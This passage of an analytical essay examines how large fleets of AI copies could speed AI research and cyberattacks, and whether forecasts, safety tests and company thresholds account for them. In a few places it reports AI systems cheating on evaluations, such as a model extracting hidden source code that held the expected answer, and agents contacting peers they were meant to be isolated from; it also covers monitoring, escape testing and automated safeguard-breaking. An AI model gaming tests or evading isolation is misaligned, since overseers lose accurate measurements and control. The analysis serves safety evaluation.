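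Faster research would make the danger early mainly relative to defences, rather than relative to superhuman AI, because it shortens any period in which a fleet is dangerous but its members are not yet superhuman. Suppose hospitals need two years to replace their vulnerable software, and a model that can exploit it is four years away. If AI researchers do those four years of work in one, the model will arrive a year before the hospitals are ready.

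### Crowding, speed and harder ideas

The "stepping on toes" parameter λ, which Ord applied to teams of agents, applies to AI researchers too. If n researchers each work s times as fast as a person, and nothing else holds them up, their rate of progress is proportional to

s × n^λ.

With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast, because many of them try the same ideas. If the original team instead thought ten times faster, it would achieve the same gain without any extra duplication, because it would in effect have ten times as long.

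Despite the crowding, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would usually choose many slower copies over fewer faster ones. In Erdil's example with DeepSeek-V3, nearly doubling the speed of each copy allowed only one sixty-fourth as many copies per chip. With λ at 0.5, that reduction would cut progress to an eighth, a far greater loss than the extra speed could make up for.

Research also becomes harder as the easy discoveries run out. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a standard equation for this:

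Ȧ = δ R^λ A^(1−β).

A is the level of AI technology, Ȧ is how fast it rises, R is research effort, and δ is a constant. The larger β is, the faster ideas become harder to find. If λ and β are both 0.5, then each time the technology doubles, the developer needs twice as much research effort to keep it growing at the same percentage rate.

Genewein and colleagues give an example from the chip industry. By one estimate, sustaining Moore's law, the exponential improvement in chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers today as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. A developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other jobs, or within weeks by installing new ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the same budget would pay for 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months.

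The comparison shows how quickly an AI workforce could grow, but the 18-fold increase in human researchers only kept progress steady. An 18-fold increase in AI researchers would speed up progress at first, but the effect would fade as ideas became harder to find, unless the workforce kept growing. Genewein and colleagues also limit the argument to the thinking part of research, since AI researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

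### Running out of experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a company multiplied its researchers by a hundred without buying more chips, a hundred times as many researchers would compete for the same chips. How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Labour and computing power are substitutes if a clever researcher can learn from one small test what a careless one learns from ten large ones, but they are complements if every promising idea needs a large test before anyone can trust it, because extra researchers are then less useful without extra chips.

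Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company will use about σ% more computing power per researcher. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows how much research effort would grow if a company had more researchers but no more chips, assuming both inputs start out equally important and ignoring any crowding.

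| | 100 times the researchers | 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 2 times the effort | 2 times the effort |
| In between (σ = 1) | 10 times | 100 times |
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 30 times | 2,550 times |

In the first row, even an unlimited workforce could only double the effort. A dangerous model might still arrive months or years earlier, but the extra effort could not start an explosion in which each improvement made the next one come faster.

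Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected figures on staff, wages, chip prices and computing power for 2014 to 2024, but their two models gave opposite results. In one, σ was 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. In the other, it was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

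The models differ in what they count as an input. The first counts raw computing power, which became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their research costs, as we would expect if computing power can replace labour. The second counts experiments close to the size of the newest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments.

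The second model describes the problem better if small experiments are a poor guide to large models, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed, based on a 2024 press report about OpenAI, that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. They also had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year.

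Whitfill and Wu later co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls the earlier findings inconclusive. It cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, nearly the reverse of the split Whitfill and Wu assumed. It also proposes a better test, in which a company would randomly vary the labour and computing power it gives its teams and compare their progress. AI workers could supply the labour, which would make the test cheaper.

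Computing power could also limit what the developer gains from a discovery. Cunningham and colleagues describe evidence that many algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would help only until they had made full use of the available training chips. A fleet of AI researchers might then discover several years' worth of improvements in a few months, but the developer couldn't use most of them until it had a bigger data centre.

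### The slow corporation

Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Lifland approach the dispute with a thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. Three companies do AI research with the same total computing power but very different workforces.

| | Researchers | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | One week | None better than NormalCorp's median |
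| NormalCorp | 4,000 | One year | Like a leading AI company today |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | Fifty years | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers, each working fifty times as fast as a person. AI 2027, a scenario co-written by Lifland, gives roughly these numbers for the point when AI first surpasses human AI researchers.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp makes progress at least ten times as fast as SlowCorp. By symmetry, AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is about twenty times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be far slower but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why extra labour stops being useful at almost exactly the amount human companies happen to have.

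Their guess of a twentyfold multiplier already allows for a severe shortage of experiments. They assume that crowding gets worse as a company grows, with λ falling to 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000 researchers. Fifty times as many researchers would then be worth about 3.2 times as much, and working fifty times faster would raise this to 160, before counting the researchers' better quality. The multiplier would be only twenty if limited computing power cancelled most of that gain.

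The most likely explanation for an asymmetry is that companies already balance researchers against chips. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water would produce very little, but one with a hundred times as much as usual would hardly produce more than before. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that computing power for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years without researchers or chips becoming useless, so the useful range must be wide. This answers the objection that computing power itself is the limit, but not the objection that the limit is the number of near-frontier experiments, because the size of those experiments grew too.

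Research methods have also adapted to the present mix of people and chips. SlowCorp might fail partly because it used methods designed for a normal workforce, and AutomatedCorp would not gain as much from using those same methods as SlowCorp lost. However, AutomatedCorp would have fifty years of thinking time to develop better methods.

Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who think fifty times more slowly than we do but have the same computers. A human AI company would look to them as AutomatedCorp looks to us, and they could doubt its advantage for the same reasons. The example shows that a general feeling about diminishing returns can't establish where returns actually diminish, which Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

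Two of the assumptions about AutomatedCorp look generous. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that its researchers have enough variety in their ideas, but Li and Hai found that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The assumed speed also looks high. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three, so the copies would need to work at most about 17 times faster than a person in each hour. Even ten times faster would probably require future models that use far fewer tokens per task, as it would for Amodei's geniuses.

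Running more copies would not fully make up for lower speed. If AutomatedCorp ran five times as many copies at a fifth of the speed, and λ were 0.3, its researchers would contribute about a third as much.

### First-year students and Alec Radford

Most models of AI research treat researchers as interchangeable units of effort, a simplification Tadepalli objects to. In such a model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, for much the same reason that ten thousand average physicists might not have found general relativity.

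His own model divides AI research into tasks. "Capability" is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is how much work a given set of chips can do on those tasks, so it determines the size of the AI workforce. People still have to do everything else. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, even an unlimited number of copies can raise total research effort to at most

(1 − α)^(−2.56)

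times what the human staff would achieve alone. (The exponent depends on how badly a shortage of one task holds back the others, and this value comes from the figure Tadepalli uses in his calibration.) If AI can do half of the tasks, the ceiling is about six times. If it can do nine-tenths, the ceiling is about 360 times. The remaining tasks therefore matter enormously, as in Amdahl's law.

Greater capability is not enough by itself either, because a developer that automates more tasks with the same chips has fewer AI copies to work on each one. Tadepalli finds that progress can keep accelerating without more chips or people only if both the AI workforce that the chips can support and the ceiling set by the human tasks more than double each time cumulative research doubles.

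His central estimates are 1.07 doublings for the workforce and 3.45 for the ceiling, so both conditions hold, though the first only barely does. But the plausible ranges are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for the workforce and from 0.60 to 8.22 for the ceiling. When he repeatedly drew the uncertain quantities at random, an explosion followed in 49% of cases. In 80% of cases, efficiency was the weaker of the two.

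This result is surprising if you think AI research needs better minds to speed up. It suggests that developers may have more trouble getting enough work out of their chips than making models able to do more kinds of work. However, Tadepalli infers the growth in capability from METR's time horizons, which assumes that the tasks AI can't yet do are the ones that take people longest. As Ngo's commenter pointed out, the length of a task is a poor guide to what it requires. Choosing a promising research direction might take an experienced scientist only ten minutes. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so the true odds could be lower than its estimate of 49%.

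### Does each improvement pay for the next?

Cunningham and colleagues ask a similar question using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find further improvements. Progress accelerates by itself if each gain leads to a larger one.

By one estimate, algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, while the staff and computing power devoted to research also roughly triple. On these figures, tripling research effort triples efficiency, which raises a model's score by about seven points. To keep the loop going without more staff or chips, those seven points would have to triple research effort again, or add about 15% more effort per point.

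The real increase seems to be lower than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if they were right, this would be a compound increase of only 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would have become about nine times as productive.

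Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though they think it is strengthening. An average over 16 points could hide a recent rise, since moving from a good model to a better one may speed up research far more than moving between two poor ones. The threshold is also uncertain, and would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%, if algorithms improve tenfold a year, as other estimates suggest.

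AI that speeds up AI research can bring the danger forward even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. If AI doubles the speed of research and companies keep adding chips and staff, progress could stay at twice its usual speed for years without runaway acceleration.

### What has happened at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which Epoch AI developed. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without help.

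Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, but none had reached level 5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

The index measures who does the research, not how fast it moves. If people have to approve every important result, the share of work that Claude leads could rise a long way while the same few people still limited the pace. There is also no standard way to calculate such an index, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

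METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the company's staff between 12 August and 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but is very unsure of this number.

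On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute. Compute was still growing, however, so the result is compatible with the view that the loop could not yet sustain itself.

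Part of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, notes that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Anthropic's estimates also rose as it included newer models, from at least 1.5 times in the document for Opus 5.5 to 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. According to thezvi, METR's result is several months ahead of the timeline in AI 2027, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

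Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gives these estimates little weight because people answered quickly in informal polls. Even if the estimates were accurate, the company would not necessarily move 12 times as fast. If staff did 55% of their work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed, they would finish everything only about twice as fast.

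The newer answers don't clearly pass the test set by Cunningham and colleagues either. The test's threshold is a 15% productivity gain per point on the index, and at that rate productivity doubles over about five points. If the new model scores more than five points above Mythos 5, a doubling is too small a gain to meet the threshold.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), argues that publishing the details could help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but withholding them leaves the public relying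 on METR's judgement. METR did dispute part of the company's account, though. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration.

The estimate could be too high for other reasons. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI may have improved more on these than on other tasks. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. On the other hand, METR saw no important obstacle in algorithms, chips or data that would stop further progress over the next year. METR also says its understanding of these obstacles changed several times during the study, so its finding is weak evidence against the second estimate by Whitfill and Wu.

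A doubling is much less than the twentyfold gain that Greenblatt and Lifland expect for AutomatedCorp. But Anthropic's agents mostly act as assistants, and METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. The doubling therefore shows what a large AI workforce can add while people still direct it, so we can't simply extend the trend to one that directs itself.

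### Faster at what?

AI researchers might speed up some capabilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. They think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate soon, along with other work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and software.

Large numbers of copies should be especially good at producing training material for such work. One copy can write a programming problem, another can attempt it, and an automatic test can mark the answer. The pairs hardly need to coordinate. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which one generation of AI uses extra computing time to produce better answers and developers train the next generation on them. This loop depends on a reliable way to tell which answers are better. For open-ended work,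 such as judging whether a research programme is worth ten years of effort, nobody has a quick and trustworthy test.

The gains might also come in spurts. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they make that one almost free, the total cost falls by just under half, and then progress slows until somebody improves the other.

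Finding and exploiting software flaws is well suited to a narrow acceleration because an agent can usually tell within minutes whether an attack on a test system has worked. Faster AI research would therefore probably bring dangerous cyber capabilities forward more than biological ones. Developers could generate millions of practice networks for the next model to attack, but they have no comparable way to give it practice at laboratory work.

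## Do forecasts and safety tests account for many copies working together?

Suppose a company trains a model that could shut down a country's hospitals if a million copies worked together, but not if a thousand did. The model would become dangerous once somebody could run a million copies. Forecasters and safety testers would have to anticipate this, but they mostly study one copy at a time.

### From a thousand copies to a million

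If the number of copies an operator can run grows g-fold each year, going from n₁ copies to n₂ takes

log(n₂/n₁) / log g

years. Going from a thousand to a million takes three years at the tenfold growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, and about 2.1 years at MacAskill and Moorhouse's 25-fold.

A leading developer would rarely have to wait that long, because it probably has enough chips already. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could have run about 2.2 million copies at 100 tokens a second in 2025, so it could have run a million by diverting a little under half of that capacity from its customers. Installing new chips takes weeks, but moving existing ones between jobs takes hours, so at such a company the fleet becomes dangerous almost as soon as the model does.

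The wait is longer for an operator who can run only a few copies. A future model might need a thousand times as much computing power per copy as today's, so a company that can now run two million copies could run only two thousand of the new model. Or a criminal group might steal a model but have only enough chips for a thousand copies. The group would benefit from better chips and more efficient software, but it couldn't count on investors to fund more hardware every year. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that these improvements alone cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload fourfold a year. At that rate, the group would need five years to reach a million copies on a constant budget. In their example, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

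A delay of several years weakens the case for early danger, because individual models would improve in the meantime. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's time horizons have doubled about every four months. At that rate they would double nine times in three years, so a new agent could complete tasks about 500 times as long. One copy of the new model might then do what the operator had wanted a million copies of the old one to do. Large numbers of copies are therefore most likely to bring the danger forward when the chips to run them already exist.

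However, an operator may not need all million copies at once. After t years, a fleet that starts with a thousand copies and grows tenfold a year has done

1,000 × (10ᵗ − 1) / 2.3

years of work. A million days of work is about 2,740 years, which the fleet would finish in a little over ten months if the copies could divide it freely. It would need a million copies at once only if it had to finish within a day, perhaps because defenders would notice the attack and respond.

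### What a time horizon leaves out

METR measures the 50% time horizon by giving one agent a fixed budget for each of many tasks and checking whether it does at least as well as a person did in a known amount of time.

A fleet can work faster and do more without raising its horizon. Speed doesn't raise the horizon because it measures how long a task would take a person, not the agent. Doing more tasks of similar length doesn't raise it either. If a fleet of agents with a one-hour horizon checks 100,000 files, each of which would take a person an hour, it does about fifty working years of labour, but its horizon is still one hour.

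Repeated attempts do raise the horizon. If an agent with horizon H runs a constant risk of a fatal mistake, it completes a task of length T with probability 2^(−T/H). With n independent attempts and a reliable way to recognise success, an operator can succeed half the time on tasks of length

H × log₂(1 / (1 − 0.5^(1/n))).

The last column below converts this gain into months of ordinary progress, assuming that horizons double every four months.

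| Attempts | Horizon compared with one attempt | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 times | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 10.5 times | 14 months |
| 1,000,000 | 20.5 times | 17 months |

On these assumptions, a forecast based on single attempts could be about a year and a half too late for an operator with a million copies. Most of that difference comes from the first thousand attempts. In practice, retrying would probably achieve less, because copies of one model often fail for the same reason.

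Splitting a task up can achieve far more. Suppose an agent with a one-hour horizon faces a task that takes a person twenty hours. It would need about a million attempts, on average, to finish the task without a fatal mistake. But if someone can divide the task into twenty one-hour parts and test each part before the next begins, the agent needs about two attempts per part, or forty in all. A single agent could make all forty attempts, so the improvement comes from the tests rather than the number of copies. Extra copies would save time only if some parts could be done in parallel.

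Some important work can't be checked quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest measurements. Newsroom America reports that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models designed new ways to evaluate AI. METR's staff didn't consider any of these designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A thousand copies could have produced a thousand designs, but a person would have had to read them all to find out whether any was good.

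Forecasts based on time horizons can also be too early. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real work is messier. He finds that the length of task AI could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have under METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario. He has little evidence from Anthropic, where METR found a marked acceleration. Leaving out teams of AIs makes the danger look further away, but if Naam is right, relying on tidy tasks partly cancels that error by making the danger look closer. Nobody has measured which error is larger.

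### What the published dates refer to

Most forecasts of AGI specify how capable a system must be, but not how many copies of it must exist. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Both questions require a single unified system to pass a list of tests, so a collection of specialised programs would not qualify, and the number of copies makes no difference.

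The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) in 2047. The institute uses a demanding definition, in which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition again compares AI with individual people and doesn't specify how many copies of the AI would be running.

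AI 2027 is an exception because it specifies the number of copies. It describes about 200,000 copies of an AI that surpasses human programmers in March 2027, and about 300,000 of the one that surpasses human AI researchers later that year. But the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, relies heavily on a single agent's time horizon. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months.

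When a large developer trains the first human-level model, it will probably be able to run many copies within weeks. We should therefore treat October 2032 as a forecast for a large AI workforce rather than a single AI worker. None of these forecasts covers when many less able copies, working together, might become dangerous in a single field. If breaking into hospital computer systems required only a large number of competent hackers, AI copies could do it years before the forecast dates, even if all the forecasts were correct.

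### How large would a safety test have to be?

A safety test has a similar problem, because its result depends on the resources the testers use. In a July 2026 note, METR treats an agent's score as a curve that rises with these resources, which can be measured in money, tokens or time. One score describes the agent well if the curve soon flattens, but if it keeps rising, the score largely reflects where the testers stopped.

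AISI caps some of its measurements at 2.5 million tokens. METR quotes AISI's explanation that without the cap, models succeed so often that it can't calculate their time horizons. The cap makes models easier to compare, but it isn't an estimate of how many tokens an attacker would use. When AISI tested attacks on The Last Ones, its simulated company network, it allowed up to 100 million tokens, forty times as many.

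The number of attempts can matter just as much. METR's note gives the older example of AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, which solved almost no problems on the first attempt, but more than 15% with a thousand attempts and more than 30% with a million. METR also cites Brown and colleagues, who found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt often keeps rising as the number of attempts grows 10,000-fold. But when no automatic check could identify the right answer, the usual ways of choosing one stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

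Ruling out a rare success takes a surprisingly large test. Suppose an operator has N copies, and each makes one independent attempt at an attack. The operator has an even chance of at least one success if each attempt succeeds with probability of about 0.69/N. To be 95% confident that the true probability is lower than this, testers need about

3 / (0.69/N) ≈ 4.3N

attempts of their own, all of them failures. They therefore need more than four times as many attempts as the operator they are worried about.

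For an operator with a thousand copies, this means 4,300 failed attempts. At $168 each, the typical cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy network, the test would cost about $720,000, which a developer could afford. For an operator with a million copies, the equivalent test would cost about $720 million, so testers would have to extrapolate from smaller tests. This is more reliable if they record how far each attempt got, as AISI does when it counts the steps of an intrusion, because partial progress appears long before complete success.

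Outside testers usually have much less time than an attacker, who could run a stolen model for months. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and ran five tasks, all on AI research rather than hacking.

Test results also depend on how the agents are organised. Cursor raised its lowest score on the database project from 11% to 73% by organising its agents differently, without changing the models, so a test that organises agents badly can make a capable model look harmless. METR recommends telling agents their budget and how they will be scored, since anyone who expects to have a week works differently from someone who expects to have a day. By the same reasoning, testers should tell an agent how many other agents it is working with.

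Cheating can distort the result in the other direction. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon METR measured depended heavily on how it treated the cheating. Cheating would be even harder to handle in a test of a large team, because one agent's discovery could quickly spread to the others, as happened in the Hugging Face incident.

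### When testing one copy is enough

Tests of a single copy may still miss little. Developers and outside testers already use large budgets, and the original work on time horizons gave models enough tokens for their success rates to level off. If the steps of a task must be done in order, a team can divide up little of the work, so testing one agent with a large budget is a fair test of what many copies could do.

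Much of the progress between models also can't be matched by running more copies of the old one. McFadyen and colleagues attribute the gains between generations mainly to newer models being more reliable and able to do more kinds of task, rather than making better use of the same budget. Some scores may have been almost impossible for an earlier model to reach with any budget. This fits the result on Zero Energy, which two newer models solved but GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

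METR's note describes a "tortoise-hare" pattern that is also evidence against fleets of copies matching whole organisations. It suggests that on most tasks today, agents do better than people with the same budget when that budget is small, but worse when it is large. An organisation amounts to a very large budget for human work. If agents' performance no longer improves with more spending at that scale, paying for another million copies won't help them catch up.

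These arguments depend on the curve having levelled off. On AISI's hacking tasks, the curve was still rising at the largest budgets tested, so a test that stops there could underestimate a well-funded attacker. One agent's curve also doesn't show everything a group can do. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, a single agent could not have learned how the marking program treated its answer, whatever its budget.

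### What the companies' thresholds count

In their safety frameworks, AI companies say which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity because, given suitable tools and access, it can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to use them without anyone directing each step. This describes what a model can do but doesn't specify a number of copies. It is therefore unclear whether a model that found such a flaw once in ten thousand attempts would qualify, though it might be harmless to most users and dangerous when many copies run at once.

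OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement covers both single copies and many copies working together. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes its two alternative criteria. The first is an agent that outperforms human research scientists, which applies to a single copy. The second is AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company could meet the second criterion with many copies of an AI that is only a fairly ordinary researcher.

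The article objects that nobody can measure this, because OpenAI doesn't define a generation or say how many months are "several". It proposes halting development when METR's 50% time horizon, measured by an independent body, reaches two months. This would be clearer, but it would replace a measure that includes the whole fleet with one that describes a single agent. The existing threshold would also give a late warning, because the company would discover it had crossed it only after months of very fast progress.

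Anthropic also has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, which necessarily covers all the copies that contribute. According to the same article, Anthropic used a twofold speed-up, while OpenAI used a fivefold one. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold already. If the threshold is still twofold, METR's estimate can't establish whether Anthropic has crossed it, because the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, as Infobae notes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) announced changes in August to this threshold and to the one for new biological and chemical weapons. In November, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

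The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has the threshold that most resembles a test of an organisation. A system meets it if it could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost, whether it runs as one fast copy or a thousand slow ones.

All three companies have thresholds for AI research that count the combined work of many copies. But OpenAI's threshold for cyber attacks, where large numbers of copies probably matter most, describes the model alone. OpenAI may change this. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it needed to go beyond its existing framework and would take more account of the environments in which models operate.

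A newer proposal from OpenAI would move further towards measuring the model in isolation. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that AI companies should agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction.

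Perplexity doesn't depend on how many attempts the testers allow or how they organise a team, which is an advantage, but for the same reason it can't measure what a team adds. In a list of drawbacks reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself points out that letting a model reason at length makes it much more capable but doesn't lower its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes perplexity as one measure among several and describes it as essentially a measure of the first stage of training.

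A limit on perplexity could make the number of copies more important. Suppose companies agree not to train a better predictor for two years, while they learn to monitor the models they have. If the number of copies keeps growing tenfold a year, an operator who could run ten thousand copies of the best permitted model at the start could run a million at the end. The perplexity limit would not capture this growth, but OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which could include a test of large teams.

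*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help. Such limits could restrain many AI copies working together on AI research, however capable each copy is. They would do little to stop many copies of an existing model from working together to hack computer systems.

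### Ways to measure a group

One of METR's proposed measures, the "expenditure horizon", could be adapted to groups fairly easily. It is the largest budget at which agents do at least as well as people with the same amount of money. If a team of agents finds more security flaws than human experts when each side has $10,000, but fewer when each has $1 million, the expenditure horizon is somewhere in between. If it later rose to $10 million, the agents would match human experts with enough money for about 83,000 hours of work at $120 an hour, or forty people working for a year. Testers could add a deadline, which would favour whichever side made better use of many workers at once. The horizon can't be measured once agents win at every budget, but METR suggests then comparing what each side spends to reach the same score.

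Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a test that already compares an AI system with a group of people. Anthropic pays members of the public who find ways around its safeguards. It aimed to build an automated system that would find at least as much as all of these people, who number in the hundreds, combined. In October 2026, it reported that it had succeeded, based on a comparison with what participants had found in its biological weapons safeguards between April and September. This is the company's own assessment of a narrow skill, but it shows that such a comparison is practical. The skill would also be useful to attackers, who need to get past the same kind of safeguards.

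According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now tests its defences with teams of its strongest models, which continually try to reach the internet, break out of their restricted environments, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Contact between isolated agents made the Hugging Face incident possible, and a test of one agent could not have revealed that weakness. OpenAI also monitors agents while they work, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. It estimates that this monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work itself, so monitoring a million copies would take as much computing power as running another 200,000.

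Another figure from OpenAI measures its agents' combined work but not their combined ability. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. This ratio could double because the agents had taken on harder research, or because they were doing twice as much routine checking.

A network of agents that belong to different companies would be harder to test. Tomašev and colleagues warn that such a network might reach general ability without a clear moment of arrival. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They would also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information, because a network's general ability might be forming there. Finding a cluster that crossed company boundaries would require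 records from several competing firms, since each firm could see only its own agents' side of the exchange.
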